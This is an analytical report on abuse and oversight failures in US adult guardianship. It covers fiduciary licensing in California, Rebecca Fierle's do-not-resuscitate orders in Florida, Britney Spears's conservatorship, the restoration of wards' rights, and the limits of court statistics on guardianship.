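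A credit check might have stopped Bristol, who was in bankruptcy proceedings from 2005 to 2010 and stole largely to cover gambling losses. Credit and criminal background checks might also have stopped some of the guardians in GAO's 20 closed cases. An Iowa court appointed an accountant who had a federal tax lien of $25,783, and he later misappropriated $167,325. A Missouri taxi driver became guardian of a man with Alzheimer's disease despite a conviction for armed robbery, and embezzled over $640,000. Such checks are cheap, and there seems to be no good argument against them. But only three of the 13 states that certified guardians in 2010 checked applicants' credit.

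The same cases show how much screening would miss. GAO summarised ten of the 20 in most detail, and in seven of these the guardian already held a professional licence or certificate. Three were lawyers, two were certified public accountants, one was a licensed social worker and one was a certified professional guardian. GAO deliberately looked for cases involving professionals, so this proportion can't be used to estimate how often licensed people steal. Still, lawyers generally have to pass a character review and a harder exam than any guardian does, and neither had screened out these three.

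Discipline was weak too. The certified guardian, who worked in Washington State, ran up tens of thousands of dollars in unnecessary fees on one ward's estate and failed to visit another ward for nearly eight months. She received disciplinary letters for both, but was still guardian to 86 people when GAO published its report.

News accounts of Parks's prosecution mention no earlier conviction that a background check could have found. Her departure is better evidence for licensing. In December 2015 she began resigning from 58 cases, saying that a new state law requiring professional guardians to hold a licence would make it too hard to stay in business. Another guardian had warned lawmakers that the bill would probably put private guardians "out of business". If the law drove Parks out, it did some good, but reporters had already exposed her and the criminal investigation was months old, so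 she may have had other reasons to leave.

### Twenty years of licensing in California

California has tried the kind of licensing that the 2010 certification test suggested was needed. After a Los Angeles Times series in 2005 exposed self-dealing by conservators, the legislature created the Professional Fiduciaries Bureau, which opened in 2007. According to the bureau's *Sunset Review Report 2023* (2023), applicants for a licence must have a degree or several years' experience, take 30 hours of courses, be fingerprinted and pass an exam. Licensees must take 15 more hours of courses each year and send the bureau an annual statement about their cases.

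*‘A false front’*, a 2026 investigation by the newsroom CalMatters, reported that the bureau had one employee for nearly 900 licensees, with some support from its parent department. The bureau received 174 complaints in 2025, about one for every five licensees, and had revoked five licences since 2022. Taken alone, these figures could reflect a mostly honest profession that attracts angry relatives, or a regulator that can't keep up. They also can't show whether licensed guardians behave better than unlicensed ones, because California requires paid fiduciaries to hold a licence. The unlicensed guardians available for comparison are therefore mainly relatives, who differ in many other ways.

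The bureau's handling of individual cases is more informative. Complaints about Donna Bogdanovich began within months of her getting a licence. Around 2018 someone warned the bureau that she was moving money between clients' accounts, but the bureau closed the complaint because it had no contact details for the alleged victim. In June 2019 a client called Vinyasi complained that she hadn't paid his rent. The bureau took no action at the time, and he says he eventually became homeless.

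A victim went to the Los Angeles police in 2022, and Bogdanovich later pleaded no contest to stealing over $160,000 from Vinyasi and more than $1 million from other clients. She committed some of the thefts while the bureau had her on probation. The court suspended her licence within weeks of her arrest, but the suspension didn't remove her from any of her cases. In March 2024, a bureau investigator told the court that Bogdanovich was in jail but, according to the bureau's records, still had 24 open cases and control of $2.8 million. She kept control of Vinyasi's money for nearly ten months after her arrest, until she resigned.

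Angelique Friend's case is different because she has been open about much of what she did. When her clients needed care at home, Friend, a licensed fiduciary in Ventura County, often hired Townsgate In-Home Services, a company her husband, David Esquibias, had founded. CalMatters' *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband's company* examined six conservatorships from 2019 to 2025 and found that clients had paid Townsgate $2.7 million. In four of the six, Friend also hired Esquibias as her lawyer, at the clients' expense.

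California's court rules forbid a conservator to hire relatives for profit if reasonable alternatives exist, but a judge may allow it if the conservator discloses the tie and the arrangement is in the client's best interest. Judge Roger Lund approved the payments. In one case, Townsgate received $873,000, nearly 80% of what the client, Grace Brown, had owned. Lund wrote in a tentative ruling that at least $583,000 of this had lacked prior approval and had severely depleted her funds. He said Friend might have to repay it, but his final order approved the charges.

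Friend says she complied fully with the disclosure laws, but CalMatters found at least two cases in which she hadn't told the court that her husband owned the company. Lund reasoned in a 2022 hearing that Townsgate charged at or slightly below the market price. However, a client can be charged a fair hourly rate for more hours than she needs. Another client, Mary Jane Vind, paid Townsgate about $25,000 a month, and when Friend moved her to a nursing home, the monthly cost fell to $7,500. But many people would pay a great deal to stay at home. One client's son said he was happy that his mother had been able to do so, though he hadn't known who owned the company.

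The court record shows no objection to the conflict from the clients' lawyers. Robert Baskin, whose firm represented at least two of the clients, told CalMatters he saw nothing wrong with the arrangement if Friend disclosed it and the court approved. Property records show that Baskin's family trust had lent Friend $1 million in 2018. Baskin declined to discuss the loan. Nevada's promise of a lawyer for everyone therefore protects people better if the lawyer has no ties to the guardian.

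Friend defended herself partly by pointing out that the bureau had renewed her licence every year without restriction. When CalMatters asked the bureau about her, its spokesperson replied that the court was "in a better position" to judge a fiduciary's performance. Friend was therefore citing her licence as evidence of good conduct, although the agency that renewed it left that judgment to the court. Families may reasonably assume that someone has checked a licensed fiduciary's conduct.

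### Whether more staff and power would have been enough

Carole Herman, an advocate who helped to start the bureau, says that it is "insufficiently staffed and funded" and has "no teeth". If she is right, California has never really tried licensing. The bureau is funded by licence fees, and its revenue in 2021–22 was about $635,000. It said it would need another $371,000 a year for staff under a 2021 reform law. That law also requires courts to tell the bureau when they punish a fiduciary, but this requirement has not yet been funded. The bureau feared that higher fees would drive licensees out of the profession. It has fewer than a thousand people to charge, so it will probably always be small if it depends on fees.

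Until 2023, the bureau also had no power to revoke someone's licence for refusing to cooperate with an investigation, and Bogdanovich avoided serious punishment for years by not cooperating. The honour system makes misconduct easy to hide. In a Contra Costa County case, a judge approved a settlement in which a conservator agreed to resign and the family agreed not to report her to the bureau, although the bureau's rules forbid such agreements. The conservator didn't mention the resignation in her next annual statement to the bureau.

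In July 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom appointed Nicole Dragoo to lead the bureau, about two years after the post fell vacant, CalMatters reported. The Senate must confirm her. With enough investigators, she could probably catch someone like Bogdanovich sooner, since the complaints came in years before the police got involved.

The bureau's secrecy has less to do with money. In 2023 the bureau persuaded the legislature to restrict what it may tell the public about a fiduciary, including whether a court has found that she breached her duties and whether she has family ties to companies she hires with clients' money. A family choosing a fiduciary can see little more than a heavily blacked-out form.

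A larger staff would not have settled Friend's case either, in which a judge knew about the conflict and approved the payments. That changed only after CalMatters sent the court questions and the presiding judge moved Lund to family court. At a hearing in February 2026, the new judge told Friend, whose licence had not changed, that the rule against conflicts was clear, and he doubted that he could approve her arrangements with her husband.

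## Do-not-resuscitate orders filed against wards' wishes in Florida

Rebecca Fierle, a professional guardian in Orlando, lost her career over orders she signed telling hospitals not to revive her wards, including a man who had said he wanted to live. Signing the orders took no money from anyone, whereas Parks and Bogdanovich stole from their wards, and Friend's clients paid millions to her husband's company.

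A do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order is a doctor's instruction to withhold cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if a patient's heart or breathing stops. Staff can still give oxygen, pain relief and other comfort care. The Florida House of Representatives' *Withholding or Withdrawal of Life-prolonging Procedures* (2023), a staff analysis of a later bill, explains that both the doctor and the patient must sign the form. If the patient is incapacitated, a representative such as a court-appointed guardian can sign instead. Until 2020, a guardian could do this without a judge's approval.

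### Steven Stryker's last nine months

Steven Stryker was a 75-year-old Navy veteran with a history of dementia and a narrowed oesophagus that made swallowing hard. In August 2018 he was a patient at what is now AdventHealth Orlando, which asked a court for an emergency guardian and recommended Fierle. He already had a health-care surrogate, his friend Linda Lanier, according to the Orlando Sentinel's *Man died after Orlando legal guardian filed 'do not resuscitate' order* (2019). The hospital wrote in its petition that his daughter's whereabouts were unknown. State investigators later found her contact details in a document on file at the hospital, and again with "a quick Google search", Spectrum News (2019) reported.

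Fierle moved Stryker between assisted living homes that couldn't meet his needs, and Stryker was repeatedly hospitalized. In April 2019 he entered St. Joseph's Hospital in Tampa. A psychiatrist there, Kirtikumar Pandya, concluded that Stryker couldn't make every medical decision but could decide that he wanted to live. Pandya called Fierle's reasons for the DNR order "not rational", because doctors don't generally consider Stryker's condition terminal. Pandya asked the hospital to rescind the order and hold an ethics meeting.

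Those at the meeting left the order in place on the ground that Fierle, as guardian, had the authority to decide. She also wanted staff to cap Stryker's feeding tube so that an assisted living home would accept him, according to a doctor's testimony reported in *Orlando guardian's client wanted to live, but she overruled him* (Cordeiro, 2022). Staff warned her that this was risky but capped the tube.

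On May 9, Stryker's daughter, Kim, told the court by email that Fierle insisted on the DNR order despite her father's "vocal opposition". The court's staff passed the complaint to the state office that regulates professional guardians. Stryker died on May 13, five days after staff capped the tube. Investigators interviewed Kim Stryker in July. They found a note in which the doctor who pronounced her father dead wrote that, because of the order, staff had not tried to save him.

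In *An American Horror Story*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman also blames the doctors, since only a doctor can write a DNR order. He notes that the hospital's own brochure says a patient can withdraw one at any time. Florida's rules also let patients revoke an order by saying so. If that applied to Stryker, the order should have ended when he first objected to it, but the hospital accepted his guardian's decision over his own.

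In July 2019, Judge Janet Thorpe revoked DNR orders in 98 of Fierle's cases, according to WKMG's *Florida judge revokes 'do not resuscitate' orders in 98 cases* (2019). Those cases seem to be Fierle's whole caseload in Thorpe's court, so the figure doesn't show how many orders Fierle had signed. Investigators couldn't tell either, because courts didn't generally keep such orders in guardianship files. Thorpe later wrote that Fierle had placed DNR orders on "most, if not all" of her wards, Spectrum News reported. Spectrum News counted about 450 wards in 13 counties, while CBS12 (2022) reported more than 400 in 19 counties. Thorpe told lawyers that she hadn't known the full caseload and said, "We overloaded her."

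Prosecutors charged Fierle with abuse and neglect of Stryker. The trial judge ruled that the DNR order might inflame the jurors, so they never heard about it, and any verdict would have been mainly about the feeding tube. The jury deadlocked in September 2022, and Fierle later pleaded no contest to neglect. A judge gave her four years' probation and barred her from working closely with people who need assistance during that time, according to ABC Action News.

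### Fierle's defence

Fierle told investigators that she had discussed resuscitation with Stryker and that he had agreed to the order. She said it was "an issue of quality of life rather than quantity." His wishes may have been less clear than his family believed. A nurse practitioner who heard him ask for aggressive treatment said she takes what dementia patients say with "a grain of salt", because they aren't consistent. Pandya testified that Stryker couldn't make quality-of-life decisions or understand the full scope of his illness.

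But his daughter, his friend and his psychiatrist all contradicted Fierle's account of what he wanted. The investigators also thought it unlikely that a man who had lived with his condition for years would become unwilling to tolerate it as soon as he had a guardian.

Fierle's lawyers argued that the DNR order "never came into play" because staff found Stryker already dead in his room. This could be true despite the doctor's note, because with the order in place, staff wouldn't have tried CPR whether or not it could have worked.

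Stryker's case was also a hard one for Fierle. He was a registered sex offender because he had exposed himself while drunk, so nursing homes wouldn't take him, and assisted living homes couldn't care for him. A doctor who had treated him testified that he was "a sick man" with almost no chance of a good outcome, with or without the tube, ABC Action News reported. A county inspector general who reviewed an older complaint about Fierle, over a ward she had taken on in 2008, found no inappropriate action, according to Spectrum News (2019).

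### One rule for every ward

Fierle told investigators that she filed DNR orders for wards "regularly". She may have done this to save time. A guardian who works 2,000 hours a year and has 450 wards can give each of them less than four and a half hours a year, which has to cover housing, money and medical care. Fierle had employees, so her wards could have received more than that. But asking every ward about resuscitation, calling the family and the doctor, and asking again when the ward's health changes would take up much of that time, while signing the same form for everyone takes a few minutes. If Fierle signed for this reason, she was captured, and her gain was the time she saved.

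She may instead have believed that her wards were better off without CPR. She gave the same reason to Stryker's daughter, the hospital and the investigators, and she was open about how often she filed such orders. She also kept the order in place after a psychiatrist objected, the hospital held a meeting and the daughter complained. Withdrawing it by then would have been less trouble, so at least in Stryker's case, she seems more likely to have acted out of conviction than for convenience.

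A guardian who imposes her sincere beliefs on her wards may gain nothing from it, so it isn't clear that she is captured. But her wards are in much the same position as if she were. Her rule would have matched the wishes of some wards, who would have refused CPR anyway, but only by luck. Substituted judgment requires a guardian to find out what each ward would choose. An advocate who makes one decision for everybody doesn't need to find out, and even if she asks, the answer doesn't change her decision.

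Money is a weaker explanation for the DNR orders, because a guardian who charges by the hour loses a client when a ward dies. Some allegations might complicate this. According to Spectrum News (2019), investigators said that Fierle had directly received cheques for money left in wards' accounts after they died, and that she hadn't told the court about more than $99,000 she received from an assisted living facility. They found probable cause to suspect a crime and referred the matter to state police. Nobody has shown that any of this money influenced her decisions about resuscitation.

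### Hospitals that choose and pay the guardian

There is much stronger evidence of a financial conflict in how Fierle got her wards. A patient who can't consent to a discharge may stay in the hospital, often at the hospital's expense, until a guardian agrees to a placement.

AdventHealth petitioned for guardians and also paid one of them, Fierle. Phil Diamond, the comptroller of Orange County, which includes Orlando, found that she had billed AdventHealth at least $3,956,325 from 2009 to 2019 for services to 682 patients. AdventHealth paid her an average of $130 an hour, twice the $65 limit for guardians, and she didn't tell the court. In May 2016 she billed the hospital $2,222.64 for services to one ward, then got the court's approval to take $1,192.24 from that ward for the same services.

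AdventHealth said it was "surprised and dismayed" that Fierle had withheld information from the court and billed improperly. It said it may seek a guardian when a patient has no family available and it has exhausted other efforts. The lawyer who filed its petitions for Fierle also represented her in other guardianship cases, which AdventHealth did not consider a conflict. In 2020 it decided to stop paying private guardians, according to an Orlando Sentinel story that NASGA (2020) reposted.

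If Fierle had refused an unsafe discharge, she would have risked losing AdventHealth, a client she billed $901,346 in 2017 alone. There is no proof that she accepted a bad placement to please AdventHealth, and its payments can't easily explain her decision about Stryker's tube, because a different company owns St. Joseph's. But even if she had never billed a ward twice, the arrangement would have given her a strong reason to favour AdventHealth over her wards.

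The court's clerks could have noticed the payments. The Orange County Comptroller's *Audit of the Orange County Clerk of Court's Administration* (2021) found 204 cases in which Fierle managed a ward's property but never asked the court to approve a fee. The auditors noted that guardians of property don't commonly work for free. The hospital had paid her in 117 of these cases, and some invoices in the court's files were addressed to a hospital. The clerk of courts rejected the audit's recommendations on monitoring guardians and conflicts of interest, but told the auditors that her office had changed many of its procedures.

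It is hard to say how common such arrangements are. The two New York analyses, in which hospitals and nursing homes filed at least a quarter of petitions, cover only one state and show who filed but not why. They may also understate the role of hospitals. Fierle petitioned to become guardian in more than 400 cases in two counties after 2007, according to Spectrum News (2019), and a count of petitioners would list those cases under her name, not a hospital's.

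Diamond's investigators found that in more than half of the cases they reviewed, Fierle had billed AdventHealth for work at least a month before the guardianship case opened. In one, she had billed it for nearly three years, then told the court that she had no previous association with the ward. Of the 682 patients, 472 never had a court-supervised guardianship. Fierle could act for such patients under a power of attorney or as a health-care surrogate or proxy, so court statistics would not include them.

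The evidence on guardianship petitions over unpaid bills, which some nursing homes file, is mostly individual cases and investigative reporting. *Supported Decision-Making*, by Whitlatch and Diller, describes a woman in her eighties in Washington, D.C., who fell behind on her rent in 2015. Her landlord would consider a payment plan only if a court appointed someone to take charge of her affairs. She agreed, and was then legally deemed unable to manage her health care as well as her money. A court restored her rights in 2018. There seems to be no national count of guardianships that begin with a debt.

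### What Florida changed

In 2020, Florida began requiring guardians to get a judge's approval before signing a DNR order, with a hearing within 72 hours in an emergency. A coalition of public guardians soon reported that the requirement was hurting dying wards. It said that some doctors had refused to give wards comfort care, and that resuscitation had injured some wards while their guardians gathered paperwork or waited for courts that missed the deadlines. Public guardians would benefit from less paperwork, but their account is plausible, because CPR can break a frail person's ribs. Fierle had apparently refused resuscitation for nearly all her wards. Under the new law, a ward whose guardian couldn't get a ruling in time would be resuscitated by default, even if the ward would have refused.

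The legislature revised the rule in 2023. *Guardianship power regarding life-prolonging procedures* (2023), section 744.4431 of the Florida Statutes, requires a professional guardian who wants a DNR order to show by clear and convincing evidence that the ward would have chosen it. The guardian can argue that the order is in the ward's best interests only if nothing indicates what the ward would have wanted. The court must hold a hearing if the ward or a close relative objects.

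A guardian can sign a do-not-resuscitate order without court approval for a ward in hospital if two doctors record that death is imminent, that recovery isn't reasonably probable and that resuscitation would cause harm or additional pain. The guardian must also notify the family, and can't sign if anyone has objected or if the order goes against the ward's expressed wishes. The guardian must tell the court within two business days.

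Fierle couldn't have used this exception for Stryker, because he and his daughter objected. She would probably also have needed approval to cap his feeding tube, since the section covers life-prolonging procedures, which in Florida include artificial feeding. But nobody seems to have published how many DNR orders guardians have requested since 2020, how many of those requests judges have refused, or how many orders guardians have signed without asking a court.

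Florida also tried to make caseloads like Fierle's visible. A 2022 law required a statewide database that judges could use to see how many wards a guardian has. In 2025 OPPAGA, the legislature's research office, found that the database worked but was incomplete. OPPAGA could identify the guardian in only 56% of active professional cases, partly because many court records list the holder of the insurance bond instead. For 35% of the cases, the database had no record of whether the guardian had filed the required reports. One clerk said the database had listed a guardian as compliant when the clerk's office knew the guardian was not.

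The state office that received Kim Stryker's complaint still does little to check on guardians. State auditors reported in 2025 that it monitored the 566 registered professional guardians mainly by asking them to fill in a questionnaire about their own compliance, according to Fox 4's *'Appalling findings'*. Matthew Tracy, the deputy auditor, told senators that the results of this follow-up audit were in some respects "worse the second time around." Of the four judges OPPAGA interviewed, one was using the database, two were waiting for access and one hadn't known it existed.

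## Britney Spears and the difficulty of ending a guardianship

Steven Stryker objected to his guardian's decision, but the hospital followed the guardian. The singer Britney Spears had money, a lawyer and a public following during her conservatorship in California, which lasted from February 2008 to November 2021. If abuse lasts because wards can't make themselves heard, she should have done much better than Stryker.

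### Thirteen years of objections

Spears's father, Jamie Spears, petitioned for the conservatorship in 2008, around the time she was placed on two involuntary psychiatric holds. She told a lawyer she consulted that she didn't want her father in charge, according to *Britney Spears quietly pushed for years to end conservatorship*, a New York Times article carried by the Las Vegas Sun and based on confidential court records. But the judge, Reva Goetz, found her incapable of hiring a lawyer and appointed one, Samuel Ingham. Goetz gave Jamie Spears control of his daughter's daily life and, with a co-conservator, her money.

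Within a year, Spears had released a number-one album and was preparing for almost 100 shows. By 2021 her father was drawing about $16,000 a month from her estate, plus $2,000 for an office. The court also let him take 1.5% of gross revenue from her Las Vegas residency, which reportedly earned $138 million, so his share would have been about $2 million. He earned more when she performed more, and he would lose his salary if the conservatorship ended.

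At a closed hearing in 2014, Ingham said that Spears urgently wanted the conservatorship to end and wanted to explore removing her father, who she believed was drinking. Her father's side replied that he had never failed a scheduled alcohol test. He had taken one random test and refused any more. The judge sided with him, asking, "who is she to be demanding that of anybody?" Before considering an end to the conservatorship, the judge wanted Spears to have a year of clean drug tests and work steadily with a therapist, and did not promise to end it even then. The judge and the lawyers also raised the possibility that Spears's boyfriend was behind her discontent.

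In 2016 Spears told a court investigator that the conservatorship was an "oppressive and controlling tool against her". She had $2,000 a week to spend and couldn't make friends without her father's approval. The investigator concluded that the conservatorship was still in her best interests because of her complex finances, intermittent drug problems and susceptibility to undue influence. The investigator also called for "a pathway to independence", but the conservatorship lasted another five years. In 2019 Spears told the court that she had been forced into a mental health facility as punishment for objecting during a rehearsal.

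Her father's representatives said that he acted out of love and protected her from exploitation. KQED's *Britney Spears is headed to court to address her conservatorship* quotes an earlier court filing in which Spears similarly said that the conservatorship had "rescued her from a collapse". Her father's lawyer also argued that she could have asked to end it at any time and never had. Nobody seems to have filed a petition, but Ingham had told the judge in 2014 what she wanted.

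Spears paid the lawyers on both sides. Ingham could charge up to $10,000 a week, according to Business Insider's *Britney Spears' lawyer was appointed without her say* (2021). One of her father's legal teams billed $890,000, more than eight years of her allowance, for about four months of work that included a media strategy to defend the conservatorship.

On 23 June 2021, Spears told the court in public that the conservatorship was abusive. "These are entirely her words," Ingham said beforehand, according to Jordan News' *Britney Spears courtroom plea spurs questions for her lawyer*. She also said she hadn't known she could petition to end it, according to YourTango's *Britney Spears's Lawyer Has Made $3 Million From Her Conservatorship*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2014 hearing, unless she knew she could complain but not that a formal petition would require a ruling.

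A week later, Judge Brenda Penny declined to remove Spears' father from the conservatorship. Snopes' *Judge Denies Request To Remove Father from Britney Spears’ Conservatorship* (2021) notes that the ruling was on a request from November 2020, not a response to her speech. In July, Ingham resigned and Penny let Spears choose her own lawyer, Mathew Rosengart, who petitioned to remove her father. Jamie Spears opposed the petition and called his daughter "mentally sick", then agreed to step down, according to HeinOnline's *Overprotected* (2021). In September he asked the court to end the conservatorship, and Penny suspended him. She ended the conservatorship on 12 November without requiring a new psychological evaluation.

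None of these rulings found that Jamie Spears had abused his daughter or stolen from her. According to the news aggregator REDEF, Rosengart's investigator alleged that a security firm had captured her text messages, including some to her lawyer. Father and daughter settled their remaining dispute in 2024, so the allegation never went to trial.

The record fits one of the disability advocates' predictions, that bad cases should contain early complaints that had no effect. But Spears wasn't silenced in the way they describe. Ingham relayed her complaints, an investigator wrote them down and a judge heard them. In the deterrence model, the chance that the ward would speak up was high, and the chance that a judge would act was low. She was free less than five months after she spoke publicly. Her new lawyer probably helped, but so did the publicity, which very few wards could attract.

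### Proving that a guardian is no longer needed

Spears never had to prove that she could manage her own life, because by the end nobody argued that she couldn't. Other wards may have to prove it against a guardian who opposes them. Wood and Pogach (2018), in *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights*, counted 12 states that guaranteed a lawyer to people trying to end a guardianship. In other states, the ward must find a lawyer, usually without the money to pay one. Some lawyers hesitate to take such a client because a court has found the person unable to make legal decisions, which include hiring a lawyer.

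The standard of proof varies too. Wood and Pogach found two states that followed the model law, which requires the other side to prove that the guardianship is still necessary. Seven required a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), and eight required clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard. According to a webinar by Wood, Pogach and colleagues (2018), also called *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights*, the other 34 had no standard in their statutes. A ward in one of those states may not know how much proof the judge will require.

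A guardian may oppose ending the guardianship because they fear someone will exploit the ward, or because they want to keep collecting fees. A judge can have trouble telling which. In either case, the ward's money may pay for the opposition, as Spears's did.

Evidence about how a ward is doing may not help a judge much in deciding whether to end her guardianship. The judge can take bad results as a sign that she needs a guardian and good results as a sign that the guardian is succeeding. As an invented example, suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the ward could manage alone, and that 90% of wards who could manage alone do well under guardianship, as do 80% of those who couldn't. Seeing the ward do well should then raise the judge's estimate only to about 53%.

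The judge would learn more by letting the ward make some decisions again for a year. If 90% of capable wards coped with this and 30% of the others did, success would raise the estimated chance that the ward is capable from 50% to 75%. By this reasoning, the year of clean drug tests that the judge wanted from Spears would have been weak evidence, because she would have passed them under supervision.

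### How often courts restore rights

The main attempt to study this is *Restoration of Rights in Adult Guardianship* (2017), by Wood, Teaster and Cassidy. According to Whitlatch and Diller, they reviewed the law in every state, held a round table of experts and asked sites in Minnesota, Washington, Illinois and Kentucky to search court files. The search found 275 cases in three years, or about 90 a year across all four states. Pennsylvania, which wasn't in the study, had 20,666 active guardianships at the start of 2026, according to the Office of Elder Justice in the Courts' *2025 Annual Report*.

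Restoration is clearly rare, as it is in Virginia, but nobody knows how many wards could manage without a guardian.

Wood and Pogach describe a woman in her thirties in Washington, D.C., who got a guardian because she was too ill to consent to life-saving treatment. She survived and went to a nursing home. She wanted to leave and seemed able to live in the community, but her guardian, a relative, wouldn't help her plan the move. A lawyer from a disability rights organisation won her rights back.

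Whitlatch and Diller mention four clients of a New York law school clinic who had agreed to guardianship when they faced eviction. No court had found them incapacitated. They ended up in institutions anyway. The guardianships continued long after the evictions, until the clinic had them removed.

Regular review would help wards who don't know that they can petition. Since June 2024, Pennsylvania courts have had to hold a review hearing if evidence in the original case suggests that the person's condition might change. A 2025 amendment lets a judge refuse a petition for review if the court held a review hearing in the previous 180 days and the petition raises nothing new. This limits repeat petitions, but a ward whose only argument is that she still objects may have to wait.

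### Lawyers who argue for what the client wants

Nevada promises a lawyer to everyone facing guardianship, and Pennsylvania has done so since June 2024. Ingham's 13 years as Spears's lawyer suggest that it also matters who the lawyer is and what the lawyer does. Some evidence on this comes from a Pennsylvania pilot project in which MidPenn Legal Services, a legal aid organisation, represented people aged 60 and over in four counties who had no private lawyer. *Trends 2025* (2025), a collection from the National Center for State Courts, compares the project's results with statewide results.

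| Result of the petition | Pilot cases | Statewide |
|---|---|---|
| Full guardianship | 40% | 79% |
| Limited guardianship | 28% | 4% |
| No guardianship | 32% | 17% |

Statewide, 99% of people in this age group had a lawyer at the hearing, so this mainly compares kinds of lawyer. MidPenn could give its lawyers special training and assign the same ones to many cases. They spent a median of 14 hours on each case, which cost about $1,447. Counties paid court-appointed lawyers an average of $1,014 per case in 2023.

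Nobody assigned cases or counties to the pilot at random, so the judges who agreed to take part may already have been more open to alternatives, and the people in it may have been less impaired. The comparison is also inexact, according to the article, because the statewide totals include some petitions and orders from cases that began or ended outside the study period.

The pilot was small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The percentages match the 57 cases that had finished by the end of November 2024, which give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Another 28 cases were still open, but even if all of them ended in full guardianship, the pilot's rate would rise only to 60%. Differences between the counties are a more serious problem.

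The figures also don't show whether the people who kept their rights were better off. Some may have gone without care or lost money to relatives, but the published results include no follow-up. The pilot offers little evidence about leaving a guardianship. The Office of Elder Justice in the Courts' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 35 cases in which MidPenn represented someone who already had a guardian. In 28 of them, the court had scheduled the hearing because a guardian's annual report was late or missing.

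Michigan tried to address the problem before guardianships were granted. In a 2024–25 pilot in four counties, staff reviewed each potential guardianship to see whether social services or another alternative would be enough. Bay County granted 45% fewer guardianships over the period, according to From Common Ground's *Bay County reduces adult guardianships by 45%*. But the article singles out Bay County as a success, so the results elsewhere were probably weaker.

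### Supported decision-making and undue influence

People who use supported decision-making never lose their legal rights, so they don't have to win them back. The evidence for its benefits is mostly indirect. Kohn cites research linking a sense of control to better mental and physical health, and Whitlatch and Diller cite decades of studies linking self-determination to better lives. None of this research shows that supporters protect people from exploitation better than guardians do. In 2022, Whitlatch and Diller knew of no American pilot aimed mainly at older people whose only disability was dementia.

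Israel has more experience. By September 2021, its courts had issued about 700 orders on requests to appoint supporters, around a quarter of them for older people. In an early case, a widow with Alzheimer's disease strongly opposed having a guardian and wanted a close friend to help with her money, and the judge allowed it. She got a guardian when her condition became severe, but she had kept control for longer than she otherwise would have.

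Kohn worries that support can hide undue influence. Under some definitions, supported decision-making always ends in the person's own decision, which leaves no room for the possibility that the supporter made it. A son who wants his mother's house could explain her options so that only one sounds sensible, then tell the bank what she has "decided". Proponents of supported decision-making statutes say that the statutes can protect banks and doctors from liability for relying on a support agreement. That protection makes it easier for a disabled person to get a decision accepted, but it also gives the bank less reason to question the son.

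Whitlatch and Diller accept that exploitation is a real risk, but not one unique to supported decision-making. They cite an estimate that at least 3.5 million older Americans suffered financial abuse in 2017. They recommend writing safeguards into the agreements. Kohn notes that having several supporters should also help, because isolated people are easier to exploit. In dementia cases, Israeli judges often appoint a supporter for only six months to a year, and may require court approval for large transactions such as selling a home. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the court again, and nobody seems to have compared rates of exploitation among similar people with supporters and with guardians.

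Fear of undue influence can also keep someone under guardianship. It was one of the investigator's reasons for continuing Spears's conservatorship, and the people at the 2014 hearing suspected her boyfriend of influencing her. Such suspicions are sometimes right, but if a judge can attribute any objection to someone else's influence, the ward has no effective way to object.

Many older people also have nobody to support them. About 24% of Americans aged 65 and over who live in the community are socially isolated, and Whitlatch and Diller say that people without trusted friends or relatives are often the ones who get guardians. Israel trained about 100 paid supporters in 2020 and 2021 and bars paid guardians from the role. A paid supporter would still have a reason to keep a client dependent, but a client who has kept her rights should find it easier to leave.

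### What changed in the law

California passed a reform law, AB 1194, in September 2021, while Spears was still under conservatorship. It lets people choose their own lawyer, even one who isn't on the court's list, unless the lawyer has a conflict of interest or can't represent them zealously. Court-appointed lawyers must argue for what the client wants. Had the law been in force in 2008, Goetz would have found it much harder to refuse Spears a lawyer of her choice. The law also requires courts to report punished fiduciaries, but that requirement remains unfunded.

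Congress has done less. In July 2021, Representatives Nancy Mace and Charlie Crist introduced the FREE Act, which would have let a ward ask to replace a private guardian with a public one without proving misconduct. Senator Bob Casey proposed a Guardianship Bill of Rights Act in 2023. Both bills lapsed without becoming law.

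## What courts know about the guardianships they oversee

Nobody knows how many American adults have a guardian, or how many guardians abuse their wards. In *Limitations of "official" statistics*, the National Center for State Courts writes "We do not know" about the number of cases. Courts don't even routinely record a ward's date of birth.

GAO and many court administrators think abuse lasts because courts know so little about the guardianships they oversee. If they are right, courts that start checking on guardians should find more abuse at first, and then less abuse should occur. Texas and Pennsylvania have started these checks.

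### Where the figure of 1.3 million comes from

Business Insider attributes the usual estimate of 1.3 million cases to Brenda Uekert, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts. She also estimated that courts oversee at least $50 billion of wards' assets. *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud, Full Report* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) describes the 1.3 million figure only as "based on varying reports by selected states". An earlier estimate of 1.5 million is easier to check because *Adult Guardianships* (Uekert and Van Duizend, 2011) shows the arithmetic.

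Fourteen states (counting the District of Columbia as one) reported how many new adult guardianship cases they received in 2008, but only four of them could also report how many cases were open. Those four together had 664 open cases per 100,000 adults, and Uekert and Van Duizend applied that rate to the whole country. The last two columns below are derived from their figures.

| | Open cases | Open cases per 100,000 adults | National total at that rate | Open cases per new case |
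|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 6,783 | 1,440 | 3.3 million | 12.4 |
| Arkansas | 29,985 | 1,408 | 3.2 million | 8.5 |
| Ohio | 38,857 | 453 | 1.0 million | 5.8 |
| District of Columbia | 1,714 | 362 | 0.8 million | 4.2 |

Ohio has about three-quarters of the adults in this group, so it largely determines the result. If all four states had counted equally, the average would have been 916 per 100,000 and the national total about 2.1 million. Uekert and Van Duizend warned that the true number could be from under 1 million to over 3 million. Their estimate excludes conservatorships, for which they had no data.

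If cases begin and end at the same steady rate, dividing the number of open cases by the number of new cases per year gives the average length of a guardianship. That would be about 12 years in Vermont and 4 in the District of Columbia. Vermont may have more young wards with intellectual disabilities, who can need a guardian for decades. But the average will also look too long if courts don't close files when wards die. The outdated list in Clark County, Nevada, suggests how large that error can be. So the drop in the national estimate from 1.5 million to 1.3 million isn't evidence that guardianship has become less common.

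### Counting cases and counting abuse

In 1987 the Associated Press estimated that 300,000 to 400,000 elderly people were under guardianship, according to the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment*. AP reporters also read about 2,200 court files from around the country and found guardians' accounts missing or incomplete in nearly half of them.

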